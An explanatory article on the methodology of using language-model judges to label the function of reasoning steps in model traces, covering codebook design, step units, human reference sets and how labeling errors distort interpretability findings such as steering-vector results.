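# How Reliable Are Language-Model Judges at Labeling Reasoning Steps for Interpretability Research?

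## What step labels are and which findings rest on them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The text it writes before the answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In a trace, the model restates the question, recalls a formula, computes, expresses doubt about the result, starts over, and often checks an answer it already had. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out which parts of a trace matter for the final answer, where in the network a behavior such as checking arises, and whether an experimenter can turn that behavior up or down.

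To ask such questions researchers usually cut the trace into steps and give each step a category. A step may be a sentence, a span of words or a paragraph. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, print an example in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solves a riddle about a thing whose cities lack houses, whose forests lack trees and whose rivers are dry. "Okay, so I came across this riddle" carries the label "initializing". A sentence about cities having buildings and roads carries "adding knowledge". "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" carries "backtracking", presumably because the model stops looking for a real city at that point. (The answer is a map.)

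*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence of a reasoning trace as a step. Sentences are a compromise because they are more coherent than tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes one at a time) and less likely than paragraphs to run several steps together. The paper's traces, from hard mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

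Labeling at this scale by hand is impractical for most research groups. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models' responses to 100 olympiad-level problems. At ten seconds a sentence, one person would need more than 28 forty-hour weeks to label them, and would have to start again whenever a definition changed. So people labeled 7,067 sentences, under 2% of the total, and the language model GPT-5 labeled the full set. A model used this way is called a judge. It receives the steps and a codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for the categories, and returns a category for each step. The proportions are similar in *ReasoningFlow*, for which Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labeled 2,100 steps by hand and had judges label 247,700. The findings of such studies about the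 large set depend on the judge performing there roughly as it did on the hand-labeled set.

Judges can also grade steps for correctness, which is a different task from labeling their function. Lee and colleagues do both. One judge sorts the steps by function (planning, reasoning, restating and so on), and another decides whether each reasoning step is logically correct. They combined the correctness grades with a map of how the steps depend on each other, and found that reasoning models mostly do not build their final answers on the incorrect steps. A step's function doesn't depend on its correctness, so a wrong multiplication is still a computing step. A judge that reliably spots bad algebra may still be poor at telling a plan from a computation. From here on, "step label" means a label of function.

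### Describing, selecting and scoring

Labels do three jobs in interpretability research, and a wrong label does different damage in each.

Researchers use step labels to describe how much of each kind of reasoning a model does. In Li and colleagues' labeled data, verifying takes up 10.2% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and 4.8% of those of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. A wrong label moves text from one category to another. If the judge misses the same fraction of checks in both models, both percentages are too low but the ratio between them is still correct. If it misses a larger fraction in GPT-4o, whose prose is different, some of the gap comes from the judge. Researchers also use labels to group other measurements. Bogdan and colleagues report that planning and uncertainty sentences shift the final answer more than computing sentences do, and the label determines which group's average each sentence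 enters. Scattered mistakes would tend to pull the averages toward each other and hide a real difference. A judge that labeled sentences as planning because they looked important would create a false difference.

Researchers also use step labels to choose which activations to analyze. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to find where a model backtracks in 500 traces, averaged the activations there, and subtracted the average over the full dataset. The result is a steering vector, a direction that an experimenter can add to the activations to get more backtracking or subtract to get less. Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A wrong label adds activations from some other behavior to the average or gives the probe a false training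 example. Random mistakes mostly weaken the result, but systematic mistakes are worse because the vector then represents something other than the behavior it is named for.

The last use of step labels is to score an intervention. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) count "answer proposals", sentences in which a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. When they steered three models toward higher confidence partway through a trace, the models made about four fewer further proposals on average; steering toward lower confidence produced nearly five more. These counts depend on identifying proposals correctly, and the definition excludes hedged guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X." Steering also changed how confident the models' language was, so a judge that relies on wording could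 make more mistakes of one kind after the intervention than before it. The count could then change even if the models arrived at answers just as often. Here the bias would probably work against the reported result, because more assertive wording should make more sentences count as proposals and the count fell, but in other experiments it may favor the result.

One study can use labels in all three ways. Venhoff and colleagues report what fraction of sentences falls into each category, build steering vectors from the labeled spans, and then measure how the fractions change under steering. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's labels included some false positives and false negatives. Suppose a judge labeled every sentence that opens with "Wait" as backtracking. The steering vector would capture whatever makes a model write "Wait", adding it would produce more such sentences, and the same judge would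 count them as more backtracking. The experiment would appear to succeed, and someone would have to read the steered traces to find the error.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent labeling of the same steps gives the same labels. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, which is about people coding texts such as newspaper articles and speeches, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy. They emphasize reproducibility most, which requires that different observers who work separately but follow the same instructions produce the same data within a tolerable margin. Running a judge twice on the same steps tests stability, and giving the same instructions to a second judge or a person tests reproducibility.

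Validity is how well a label captures what the researcher says it captures. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link reliability to random errors, which make results inconsistent when someone repeats the same procedure, and validity to systematic errors. They also observe that research on language-model judges has concentrated on reliability. This is unsurprising, because rerunning a judge costs only a little money, while testing validity requires deciding what "backtracking" means and then finding evidence that the label captures it.

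A keyword rule can be perfectly reliable and still mislabel responses. *The Value Axis* (2026), a study of whether language models represent internally that they are on the right track, marks a response to a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, among them "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm". The rule marked 1,584 of 4,550 responses, and it would mark the same ones on every run. But it would also mark a response that mentions that a rectangle is actually a square, or one about how long passengers wait for a bus. It would miss a response in which the model drops its method with the words "let's go at this from the other end".

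This is a practical problem as well as a logical one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that "wait" and "try again" frequently produced false detections of self-reflection, so it uses only a small, selective list of terms. It also tests a language model as a detector, which removed false alarms and caught reflection that used no keyword, but still misjudged some responses, particularly long and complex ones. The words still provide some evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that a backtracking word follows an answer proposed in the middle of a trace at least half the time, but follows the last proposed answer about 2% of the time or less. A phrase list may be enough to divide traces roughly into two groups, but a claim about what the model is doing when it backtracks needs further evidence.

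Agreement between several judges does not show that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because if labelers cannot agree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. They add that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Language models trained on much the same text seem at least as prone to this as people are.

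An example from outside step labeling shows how a judge can distort a finding. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) had teams of three language-model agents plan a trip after giving one agent in each team a wrong destination. When every agent saw the others' messages, the measured rate of hallucination, meaning false statements, rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The judge had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, including a planner's remark that a colleague had the wrong city, so correct reports of the error could look like the error spreading through the team.

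Rodrigues then had three judges from three vendors sort the same outputs again, separating wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from those it attributed to someone else. The judges agreed well (0.763 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Counting every mention reproduced the rise, at 0.20, but counting only assertions gave a change of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rodrigues withdrew the claim. No people have checked the new labels yet, and some later runs showed a small increase in assertions, so a little spreading remains possible. But the same labels produced both the old finding and its disappearance, so a more consistent judge would not have helped.

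Step labels invite the same confusion. A sentence such as "I should double-check" mentions a check without performing one. It counts as planning under Lee and colleagues' codebook and as verifying under Li and colleagues'. Both choices are reasonable, and judges could follow either with perfect consistency. A reader who sees only "share of steps spent checking" will not know which definition the number is based on.

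### Recall, precision and prevalence

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes, so validation studies also count mistakes by category. Recall is the share of true members of a category that the judge finds. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a person found 109 mentions of possible moves in paragraphs from traces of models playing a board game, and the judge found 107 of them, a recall of 98.2%. Reporting moves that the paragraphs never mention would not change the judge's recall, but it would lower its precision, which is the share of its labels for a category that are right. Cheng and colleagues report an average precision of 0.89 for answer proposals, measured against their own hand labels, so about one in nine of the sentences the judge flagged was not a proposal by their reading.

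Both definitions take the human labels as the truth, which is itself an assumption about validity.

Prevalence is the share of steps that belong to a category. In the traces of Bogdan and colleagues, active computation made up 32.7% of sentences and stating the final answer 0.7%. The same error rate lowers precision more for rare categories. If a judge labels 10,000 steps with those proportions, finds every true member of a category and wrongly adds 1% of the other steps, it flags 3,270 computation steps correctly and about 67 wrongly, a precision of 98%. For final answers, it flags 70 correctly and about 99 wrongly, a precision of 41%, because steps outside that category far outnumber those in it.

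Which of these numbers matters depends on how the labels are used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are checks. A lenient judge marks 100 steps as checks and gets 80 right. Its 20 misses and 20 false alarms cancel, so it reports the correct share, 10%. Its labels are less suitable for building a steering vector, since a fifth of the steps it marked are not checks. A cautious judge marks only 50 steps, all correctly. It reports 5%, half the true share, but its examples are all real checks and suit a steering vector well, provided that they resemble the 50 it missed. If they all open with "Let me verify", the vector may capture that phrase rather than checking in general.

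If an experimenter then intervenes on the model, and it still makes 100 checks but states them more plainly, the cautious judge might label 70 of them instead of 50. Its precision would still be perfect, but its labels would show a false 40% increase in checking.

How accurate a judge must be therefore depends on what its labels are for. Researchers may use them to report the share of steps that show a behavior, compare two models, build a probe or a steering vector, or tell whether an intervention changed the behavior.

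## Defining the steps and the categories

Social scientists were labeling large amounts of text long before language models could do it. In this method, called content analysis, coders read newspaper articles or interview transcripts and assign categories by following a codebook. Krippendorff writes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable coding lowers the chance of reaching a valid conclusion and leaves researchers unsure what they are analyzing. To guard against this, researchers usually work in a fixed order. They choose the unit to label, define the categories, write rules for cases that fall between two categories, try the codebook on a small sample, revise it, and freeze it before the real coding begins.

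A judge can label reasoning steps, but researchers must first decide what counts as a step and what each category means. Halterman and Keith show this in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) with the word "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A language model learns some notion of a protest from its training text, but it can't work out from that which definition a researcher has in mind. The category "checking" has the same problem, since the two codebooks treat "I should double-check" differently.

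Labeling can go wrong in two ways. The researcher may give the judge only a category name or a one-line description, or the judge may receive the full definition but still apply the everyday meaning of the name. Halterman and Keith found that open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, had trouble following real codebooks without extra training. Researchers therefore need to write a good codebook and test whether the judge follows it.

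They recommend a format that both people and models can use. Each category gets a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what else it includes and what it excludes, and examples that do and don't belong. In their codebook for political violence in Pakistan, for instance, a clash between students and police is normally a violent political demonstration, because a riot needs two groups that are not state forces. They also show the model all the categories at once. A judge given only the definition of "assassination" might reasonably apply it to a drone strike, even though the codebook has a separate category for drone assassinations.

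*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "automation-ready" for codebooks meant for AI coders as well as people. It treats the codebook as a measuring instrument, and one of its examples shows how easily a codebook can leave out something the researchers know. A student wrote about treating "Leah", who had eaten bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange standing in for a patient in a class exercise, but a model with the same text and codebook did not have that information. People who label reasoning traces also have knowledge that the codebook leaves out. They have usually read the math problem, they may remember a result from thirty sentences earlier, and they have discussed the awkward cases. If any of this affects their labels, the judge should be given that information too.

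### Sentences, spans and paragraphs

People can easily read and understand a long text, but they may divide it in different places. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) therefore treats agreement about both the units and the categories as part of reliability.

Using sentences as the units mostly avoids this problem because a program can split the text at the punctuation, so every coder gets the same units. But the results then depend on how each model punctuates. Suppose one model writes "Wait, let me check 15 × 17 again: 255." and another writes "Wait. Let me check 15 × 17 again. It's 255." The second version is three sentences, which may well receive three different labels, with only one labeled as checking. If each model does this 10 times and writes 90 other sentences, checking makes up 10 of the first model's 100 sentences (10%) but 10 of the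 second's 120 (8.3%), although both models checked equally often. Counting tokens instead of sentences makes the result less sensitive to punctuation but gives longer checks more weight.

Venhoff and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to divide the trace into spans and label them in one pass, splitting a sentence if it contains several behaviors and leaving out any unlabeled tail. In a trace about drawing hearts from a deck of cards, GPT-4o split one sentence at the comma. It labeled the statement that probability problems often involve combinations as "adding knowledge" and the suggestion to start by recalling how combinations work as "deduction". This precision is useful for steering vectors because they collect activations from up to ten tokens, starting with the one just before the span, so a boundary that is a few words off changes what goes into the vector.

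But a judge that chooses its own boundaries can disagree with a person about where a step begins as well as what it is, so their labels can't simply be compared step by step. The judge can also change the text while copying it. Venhoff and colleagues print their riddle example before and after annotation, and the annotated version has sentences about a deforested area and a dry riverbed that are missing from the original. Someone may have edited the example for print, but researchers who ask a judge to return the whole text should still have a program compare it with what they sent.

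Paragraphs give the judge more context and fewer decisions, but they combine separate steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label both paragraphs and sentences in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. Their 38 traces contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences, so each paragraph label covers about 3.4 sentences on average.

The unit can also be the entire trace. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4.1 score each trace for 28 "cognitive elements", such as verification, backtracking and self-awareness. A score of 0 means absent, 1 partially present and 2 present, and the judge also marks the stretches of text that show the element. The scores let them compare 192,212 model traces with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. But the scores don't record how often an element appears, so a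 trace with one clear check and a trace with thirty can both score 2 for verification. Longer traces also give each element more chances to appear. On the problems that people and models both solved, trace length and total score had a correlation of 0.64 for people and 0.76 for models, so the researchers adjust the scores by the logarithm of length.

### One label or several, few categories or many

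Many steps do two things. If a codebook allows only one label per step, it needs a rule for which function takes priority, and that rule can affect the results more than the judge's accuracy does. Suppose that in a trace of 100 sentences, 30 compute something and 12 check something, with 8 doing both. A perfect judge would report 12% checking and 22% computing if checking takes priority, but 4% checking and 30% computing if computing does.

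Allowing several labels per sentence removes the need to choose one. The shares are then 12% and 30%, but the categories can overlap, and a sentence with both labels counts toward both averages when researchers compare categories. Agreement is also harder to measure. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* presents a method for the hardest version of this problem, in which coders both find the units in running text and give them multiple interpretations.

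A study can fall between the two approaches. Bogdan and colleagues describe one category per sentence in their main text, but in their prompt they ask GPT-4o for "one or more" and add an "unknown" category for sentences that fit nowhere else or are purely stylistic. Anyone reusing the scheme would need to know how they assign a sentence with two tags to one group.

The number of categories involves a similar tradeoff. Broad categories are easier to apply and contain more examples. But Bogdan and colleagues put backtracking and expressions of confusion together under "uncertainty management", so their labels can't show whether doubt or a change of method affects the final answer. Venhoff and colleagues label uncertainty and backtracking separately. They found moderately similar steering vectors for the two, which they attribute to models often expressing doubt before backtracking. An unclear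 boundary between the two definitions could also produce some of that similarity.

One reason to start with more categories is that they are easy to merge after labeling, whereas splitting a category requires labeling again. But each category needs enough examples. In Bogdan and colleagues' 20 traces, about 70 sentences (2.4%) were problem setup and about 20 were final answers, which is very little for testing a judge. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding (2025)*, on coding in education research, argues for keeping rare categories because an infrequent behavior may be the one a theory is about. If a researcher cares about a rare behavior, collecting more examples of it seems better than dropping it because it is inconvenient to measure.

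With 28 elements, some definitions also become hard to tell apart. Li, Kargupta and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests a particular step or conclusion, from evaluation, which judges whether the reasoning as a whole is on track. "This doesn't look right" could be either. Some of their elements are hard to locate in a trace's text, such as "productivity", the capacity to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a finite set of parts.

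Webb and colleagues distinguish between codes based on what the text explicitly states and codes that require interpretation, and they expect language models to have more trouble with the second kind. "Contains arithmetic" is close to the first kind, while "checks an earlier result" requires more interpretation because the reader has to know what came earlier.

### One sentence under four schemes

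The sentence "Wait, let me check 15 × 17 again: 255" begins with a word of doubt, introduces a check and ends with a product. The table compares the schemes and shows how each could label this sentence.

| Scheme | Unit | Categories | Labels per unit | Where the sentence could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Spans cut by the judge | Six: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation, backtracking | One per span, so a sentence can have several | Uncertainty estimation for the opening, deduction for the product |
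| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentence | Eight: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking, final answer emission | One in the main text, one or more in the prompt | Self checking, active computation or uncertainty management |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Paragraph and sentence | Three for paragraphs: General, Explore, Verify. Seven for sentences: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify, Monitor | One at each level | Verify or Analyze, with a case for Implement |
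| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | Whole trace, with supporting spans | 28 cognitive elements | A score from 0 to 2 for every element | Evidence for verification and perhaps for backtracking |

Venhoff and colleagues have no category for checking or computing. In their printed examples, GPT-4o labeled "52 * 51 = 2652" as deduction, so it would probably do the same with 255. A researcher could not use these labels to find out how often the model checks its work.

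Under Bogdan and colleagues' definitions, the sentence fits three categories because it re-evaluates something, checks a calculation and performs one. Their example of self checking includes a calculation of a circle's area, which suggests that checking should take priority. But a judge would have to infer that rule from the example, which is in a table in the paper that the judge may never see.

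The sentence guidebook of Li, Zhang and colleagues is far more detailed but still doesn't settle how to label the 15 × 17 sentence. It labels a sentence containing "let me check again" as Verify because the phrase explicitly marks a check. But it labels "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as Analyze because this is a small arithmetic check within the working, not a separate verification stage. The 15 × 17 sentence resembles both examples, and it could also be Implement, the category for calculations. The definition of Analyze excludes concrete calculation, yet a later list of tricky cases labels a slope calculation as Analyze.

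One written rule would settle the matter: a sentence that re-examines a result the trace has already stated is checking, whatever arithmetic it contains and whatever word it opens with. In Halterman and Keith's format, the entry might look like this:

- Label: CHECKING
- Definition: The sentence tests a result that the trace has already stated.
- Clarification: Redoing a calculation counts, even if the sentence contains nothing except arithmetic.
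- Negative clarification: "Wait" or "Hmm" alone is not a check. A first calculation is COMPUTING, however hesitant it sounds. Announcing a check without doing it is PLANNING.
- Positive example: "Wait, let me check 15 × 17 again: 255," after the trace has already given a value for 15 × 17.
- Negative example: "Hmm, 15 × 17 should be 255," if this is the first value given.

The rule works only if the judge can see the earlier text. Content analysts distinguish the unit that receives a label from the surrounding context a coder may consult, and a codebook should specify both. The rule also removes repeated calculations from the computing category, and a steering vector for checking will include activations from multiplication. A researcher studying arithmetic might therefore prefer the opposite rule or assign both labels.

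### Testing a guidebook on 3,087 sentences

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested how much written rules help a judge. They took their categories from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher who recorded hundreds of hours of students talking through difficult problems. Schoenfeld divided the solutions into "episodes": reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. Li, Zhang and colleagues added Monitor for brief interjections such as "Hmm" or "Hold on". Li, Fan and colleagues later used a version with eight episodes to label the 410,991 sentences described earlier.

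The 38 traces are DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, with two questions for each of 19 skills. Annotators label each trace at two levels, first paragraphs and then sentences, because a model that is verifying an answer may also plan how to verify it. Within a check, a sentence such as "Next, substitute x = 3" gets Plan at the sentence level and Verify at the paragraph level, so annotators don't have to choose between two correct descriptions. The separation isn't complete, because the guidebook also treats "let's verify" as a Verify sentence.

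Three judges labeled all the annotated data under four conditions: the basic prompt alone, with labeled examples, with the guidebook, and with both. Each cell gives the share of paragraphs and then the share of sentences for which the judge's label matched the human one.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.444 / 0.595 | 0.388 / 0.475 | 0.460 / 0.590 |
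| With examples | 0.559 / 0.604 | 0.537 / 0.504 | 0.647 / 0.628 |
| With guidebook | 0.740 / 0.676 | 0.656 / 0.577 | 0.723 / 0.655 |
| With both | 0.757 / 0.681 | 0.714 / 0.609 | 0.697 / 0.626 |

The guidebook raised GPT-4.1's paragraph accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Random guessing among three categories would score 33%, so without the guidebook the judge was not far above chance. The paragraph rules are probably hard to guess from the category names alone. "General" usually covers only the first attempt at a solution, and later paragraphs should be Explore or Verify. Once a check begins, every paragraph in it counts as Verify, including routine algebra and the final boxed answer. The share of Verify paragraphs therefore depends heavily on how much a model writes after its first attempt, which matters when comparing two models on that share.

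At the sentence level the gain was 8 points, or about 250 more sentences that matched the human labels. About 1,000 still did not. Names such as Read and Plan give a judge a reasonable idea of the category without a guidebook, so there was less to gain, and the remaining cases may be the difficult ones. Adding examples to the guidebook helped the two OpenAI models a little and made Gemini 2.0 Flash worse. (Other prompt choices come up in the section on running the judge.)

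Whether 68% is good depends on how often two people agree, and the paper gives no figure for that. It states only that annotators trained until their agreement "reaches a certain level". The judge is poor if trained annotators agree on 95% of sentences, but if they agree on 70%, it does about as well as another person, and the codebook needs fixing rather than the judge.

GPT-4.1 with the guidebook and examples scored 0.681 on all the sentences but 0.805 on the 30% subset used to compare it with smaller trained classifiers. If both scores came from the same labels, its accuracy on the other 70% would be only about 0.63. Chance alone is unlikely to create a gap that large between random subsets of this size, and the paper does not explain it, so anyone quoting the higher score should also quote the lower one.

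GPT-4.1's errors on the smaller subset are lopsided. It disagreed with the human label on about 20 of every 100 sentences. In 8 of those 20, annotators had chosen Analyze or Implement and GPT-4.1 chose Verify. The reverse happened less than once per 100 sentences. As a result, GPT-4.1 labeled 28% of the sentences as Verify while annotators labeled 20%, so a study that relied on its labels would report about 40% too much verification.

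The 15 × 17 sentence falls on this boundary, where the guidebook's examples conflict, so unclear rules may explain some of the errors. Other errors may involve ordinary calculations inside a longer check, which annotators label Implement but a judge might label Verify because of the surrounding paragraph. The two levels were supposed to handle that case. Reading fifty of the disagreements would probably show which explanation matters more, and whether to rewrite the rule or change the judge's input.

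### Piloting, revising and freezing

A pilot reveals such problems while they are still easy to fix. In the SAT study, two authors each labeled five responses with a draft guidebook, noted where it was ambiguous, and refined the definitions and examples. Three trained annotators then labeled the remaining responses. The pilot responses appear to be among the 38 used to test the judges, which would give the guidebook a slight advantage on them.

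Li, Kargupta and colleagues developed their prompts on recordings of 18 people solving problems aloud. Two annotators scored every transcript for all 28 elements, and the researchers kept the lower score. If one annotator found an element clearly present and the other found it absent, the reference score was 0. This guards against overclaiming, but it lets the more cautious annotator decide every disagreement. Using a single final score also hides which definitions the two understood differently, which is the most useful thing a pilot can reveal.

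The same annotators then reviewed the model's labels and explanations over several rounds while the authors refined the prompts. This should catch obvious mistakes, but it could also bias the annotators toward the model's interpretation, since a fluent explanation can make a doubtful label look reasonable. The pilot material was transcribed human speech, while more than 99% of the final traces came from models. A definition that works for a person solving a puzzle aloud may need changes for a model that writes "Wait" every few lines.

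Webb and colleagues tested their revised codebook on new material. Two researchers coded 92 student responses, studied their disagreements, rewrote the codebook, and used the new version to code 44 more responses, including some from a summer research program that was not in the first sample. They needed new material because a rule written to resolve ten particular disagreements will nearly always resolve those ten, even if it fails on others. A study of reasoning traces could similarly revise its codebook on one model's math solutions and then test it on new traces, including some from another model or subject if the study will cover them.

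After that, the codebook should stay fixed. If a researcher broadens the definition of checking halfway through, more sentences in the second half of the data will be labeled as checking for that reason alone. The final test sentences should also not be used to revise the codebook. Halterman and Keith set aside 15% of each dataset for testing and left it untouched during their experiments so that they would not tailor their methods to it.

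Sometimes a serious flaw turns up after the freeze. The proper fix is to write a new version and relabel everything, which is much easier with a judge than with a team of coders. The human labels used to test the judge also need to be redone, which is still slow.

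## Building a human-labeled reference set

Once the codebook is frozen, human coders label a sample of steps, called the reference set, and the researchers compare the judge's labels with theirs. At least two coders should label each step, working separately and without seeing the judge's labels, because the researchers also need to know how often people agree with each other, which the SAT study didn't report. The researchers calculate this agreement before the coders discuss their labels, because people who have just talked through their differences will nearly always agree. The coders then discuss the steps they labeled differently and settle on one reference label for each.

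Designs vary widely across four studies of model-written reasoning. Lee and colleagues label steps by function. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) labels spans with one of eight operations, such as recall or deduction, and looks for those operations in the model's activations. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani et al., 2026) marks whole traces for behaviors, such as overthinking, that may lead to socially biased answers. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu et al., 2026) labels each step with the value it expresses, such as preventing harm, to see whether stored facts about a user change how a model reasons. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa in the table are related to kappa, and for both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

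| Study | Human labeling | Judge's label visible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 31 traces, two of four authors per trace | No | Alpha 0.885 between people, 0.820 between people and the best judge |
| Jeong and colleagues | 84 spans, three of seven people per span | No | Fleiss' kappa 0.666 between people; GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 spans |
| Ramineni and colleagues | 100 traces, two authors | No | Kappa between judge and people from 0.07 to 0.84, depending on the label |
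| Fang and colleagues | 100 steps, one author | Yes | The author approved 95 labels, rejected 2 and found 3 ambiguous |

The 95% approval comes from the weakest design, although it looks like the best result. Only one coder took part, so there is no agreement between people to compare it with, and that coder saw the judge's answer.

The other three designs have gaps too. Ramineni and colleagues tried their labels on 12 pilot traces, where kappa between the two authors was 0 for one label and 0.25 for two others. After they rewrote the instructions, kappa was 1.00 for all three, but on the same 12 traces. They describe their agreement on the next 100 traces as strong but give no figures for it, which makes the judge's low scores hard to interpret. The judge's kappa of 0.30 for "outside topical knowledge", a label on which the authors' own kappa was initially 0.25, could mean that the judge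 is poor or that the two authors still read the label differently.

All the coders were authors in every study except that of Jeong and colleagues, where four of the seven were not. Authors have usually discussed the categories for months, so their agreement may come partly from those conversations, while the judge has only the written codebook. This may partly explain why agreement was lower in Jeong and colleagues' study, though its categories and sampling also differed. At least one coder should know the categories only from the codebook.

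The coders should also work from the same input as the judge. Jeong and colleagues gave annotators at most 400 tokens of context, while GPT-5 labeled the full solution. They also showed annotators spans that GPT-5 had already marked off, so the comparison tested GPT-5's labels but not where it placed the boundaries. Lee and colleagues tested their judges on traces that a person had divided into steps. When a model divided the traces, it split sentences that people had left whole nearly twice as often as people split sentences that it had left whole. Lee and colleagues still judged the overall structure of the traces to be compatible, but finer divisions can change the share of steps in each category.

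Researchers should keep the original disagreements after settling them, because they help explain the judge's errors. GPT-5 failed to match a majority label on 20 of the 84 spans, including 3 that had no majority. Jeong and colleagues also report a score that gives half credit for matching a minority vote. It implies that GPT-5 agreed with one of the three annotators on 7 of the 20 spans and chose a label that no annotator had chosen on the other 13. The 7 are closer calls than the 13, which are probably plain errors.

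### Why approving a visible label inflates agreement

Asking people to approve a judge's labels measures how many are defensible, which is a lower bar than how many match the labels people would choose themselves. One sentence that Lee and colleagues' coders labeled differently was "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X". One coder called it planning and the other called it reasoning. If a judge had labeled it planning, the second coder might well have approved that label, and might have approved "reasoning" just as easily. In the GPT-5 test, accepting the 7 labels that one annotator had also chosen would raise the judge's score from 76% to 85% without changing any of its labels.

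Fang and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap. When two other models labeled the same kind of steps independently, they matched the approved judge, Qwen3-235B, on only 77% and 80% of them. This doesn't show that the true figure is below 80%, because models may disagree with each other more than a person would disagree with the judge, but it is a reason to doubt the 95% figure.

A person who starts from the judge's answer may also search less carefully for mistakes. Lee and colleagues had one person correct a model's labels on 30 new traces. Measured by F1, a score that combines recall and precision, the model's function labels reached 0.909 against the corrected version, compared with 0.865 against labels that people had made from scratch. For the links between steps, which show what each step builds on, the two scores were 0.869 and 0.646. The two comparisons used different traces, which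 may explain some of the difference. But one would expect a larger gap for links, because someone correcting a function label only has to read the step, while finding a missing link means searching through everything before it, and a plausible set of links gives them little reason to do that. Lee and colleagues note that labeling from scratch would probably lower the scores.

Reading a model's reasoning can affect coders' labels even when they don't see the model's answer. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had people label 500 conversational remarks, first alone and then after reading a model's explanation without its label. Average kappa between coders rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for whether a remark expressed an opinion. The authors warn that more agreement need not mean more correct labels.

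The 0.22 rise in kappa reflects a small change in the labels. Coders changed only 0.74% of their sentiment labels, which can raise the raw agreement between two people by at most about 1.5 percentage points. That would raise kappa by 0.22 only if around 96% of the remarks had the same label. The study also had no group that reviewed its labels without the explanation, and a second look alone might have removed some disagreements. The evidence is more direct for cases where annotators can see the model's labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava cite Schroeder and colleagues (2025) for the finding that annotators adopt a model's suggestions even when these are wrong, and Beck and colleagues (2025) for a similar susceptibility.

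In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 label possible next steps as making progress or not, and briefly justify each label. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these labels along with their justifications. One accepted 92% of them and the other 89%. Of the 27 labels that at least one student declined to accept, both declined only 11, so they often disagreed about which labels were bad. The sample left out steps that GPT-5.6 had called neutral, which probably included many of the difficult ones.

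An approval check can still reveal a very bad judge. If a reviewer who sees the judge's labels rejects 40 out of 100, a blind test is hardly necessary. But a high approval rate can't replace a blind test.

### Which steps to label

The reference set should include steps from every model, task and experimental condition in the study. The 31 traces that Lee and colleagues labeled by hand all came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, working on math, physics and chemistry. Their judges then labeled traces from five models, including two non-reasoning models, and some of those traces contained arguments about questions such as whether to prohibit flag burning. A judge that can tell planning from reasoning in an algebra problem may have more trouble doing so in an argument about free speech. The 30 corrected traces do cover this task, but editing visible labels is an easier test of the judge.

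Ramineni and colleagues labeled traces from two Qwen3 models by hand, then used the judge on a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, and it found no overthinking. That result is plausible because GPT-OSS-120B's traces averaged 86 tokens or fewer, while Qwen3 traces typically ran to hundreds. But the judge might have missed overthinking in a terser style, and without human labels for that model, we can't tell whether it did. Steering experiments likewise need human labels for traces from before and after the intervention. Researchers should shuffle the steps and remove the names of models and conditions so that coders' expectations don't influence their labels.

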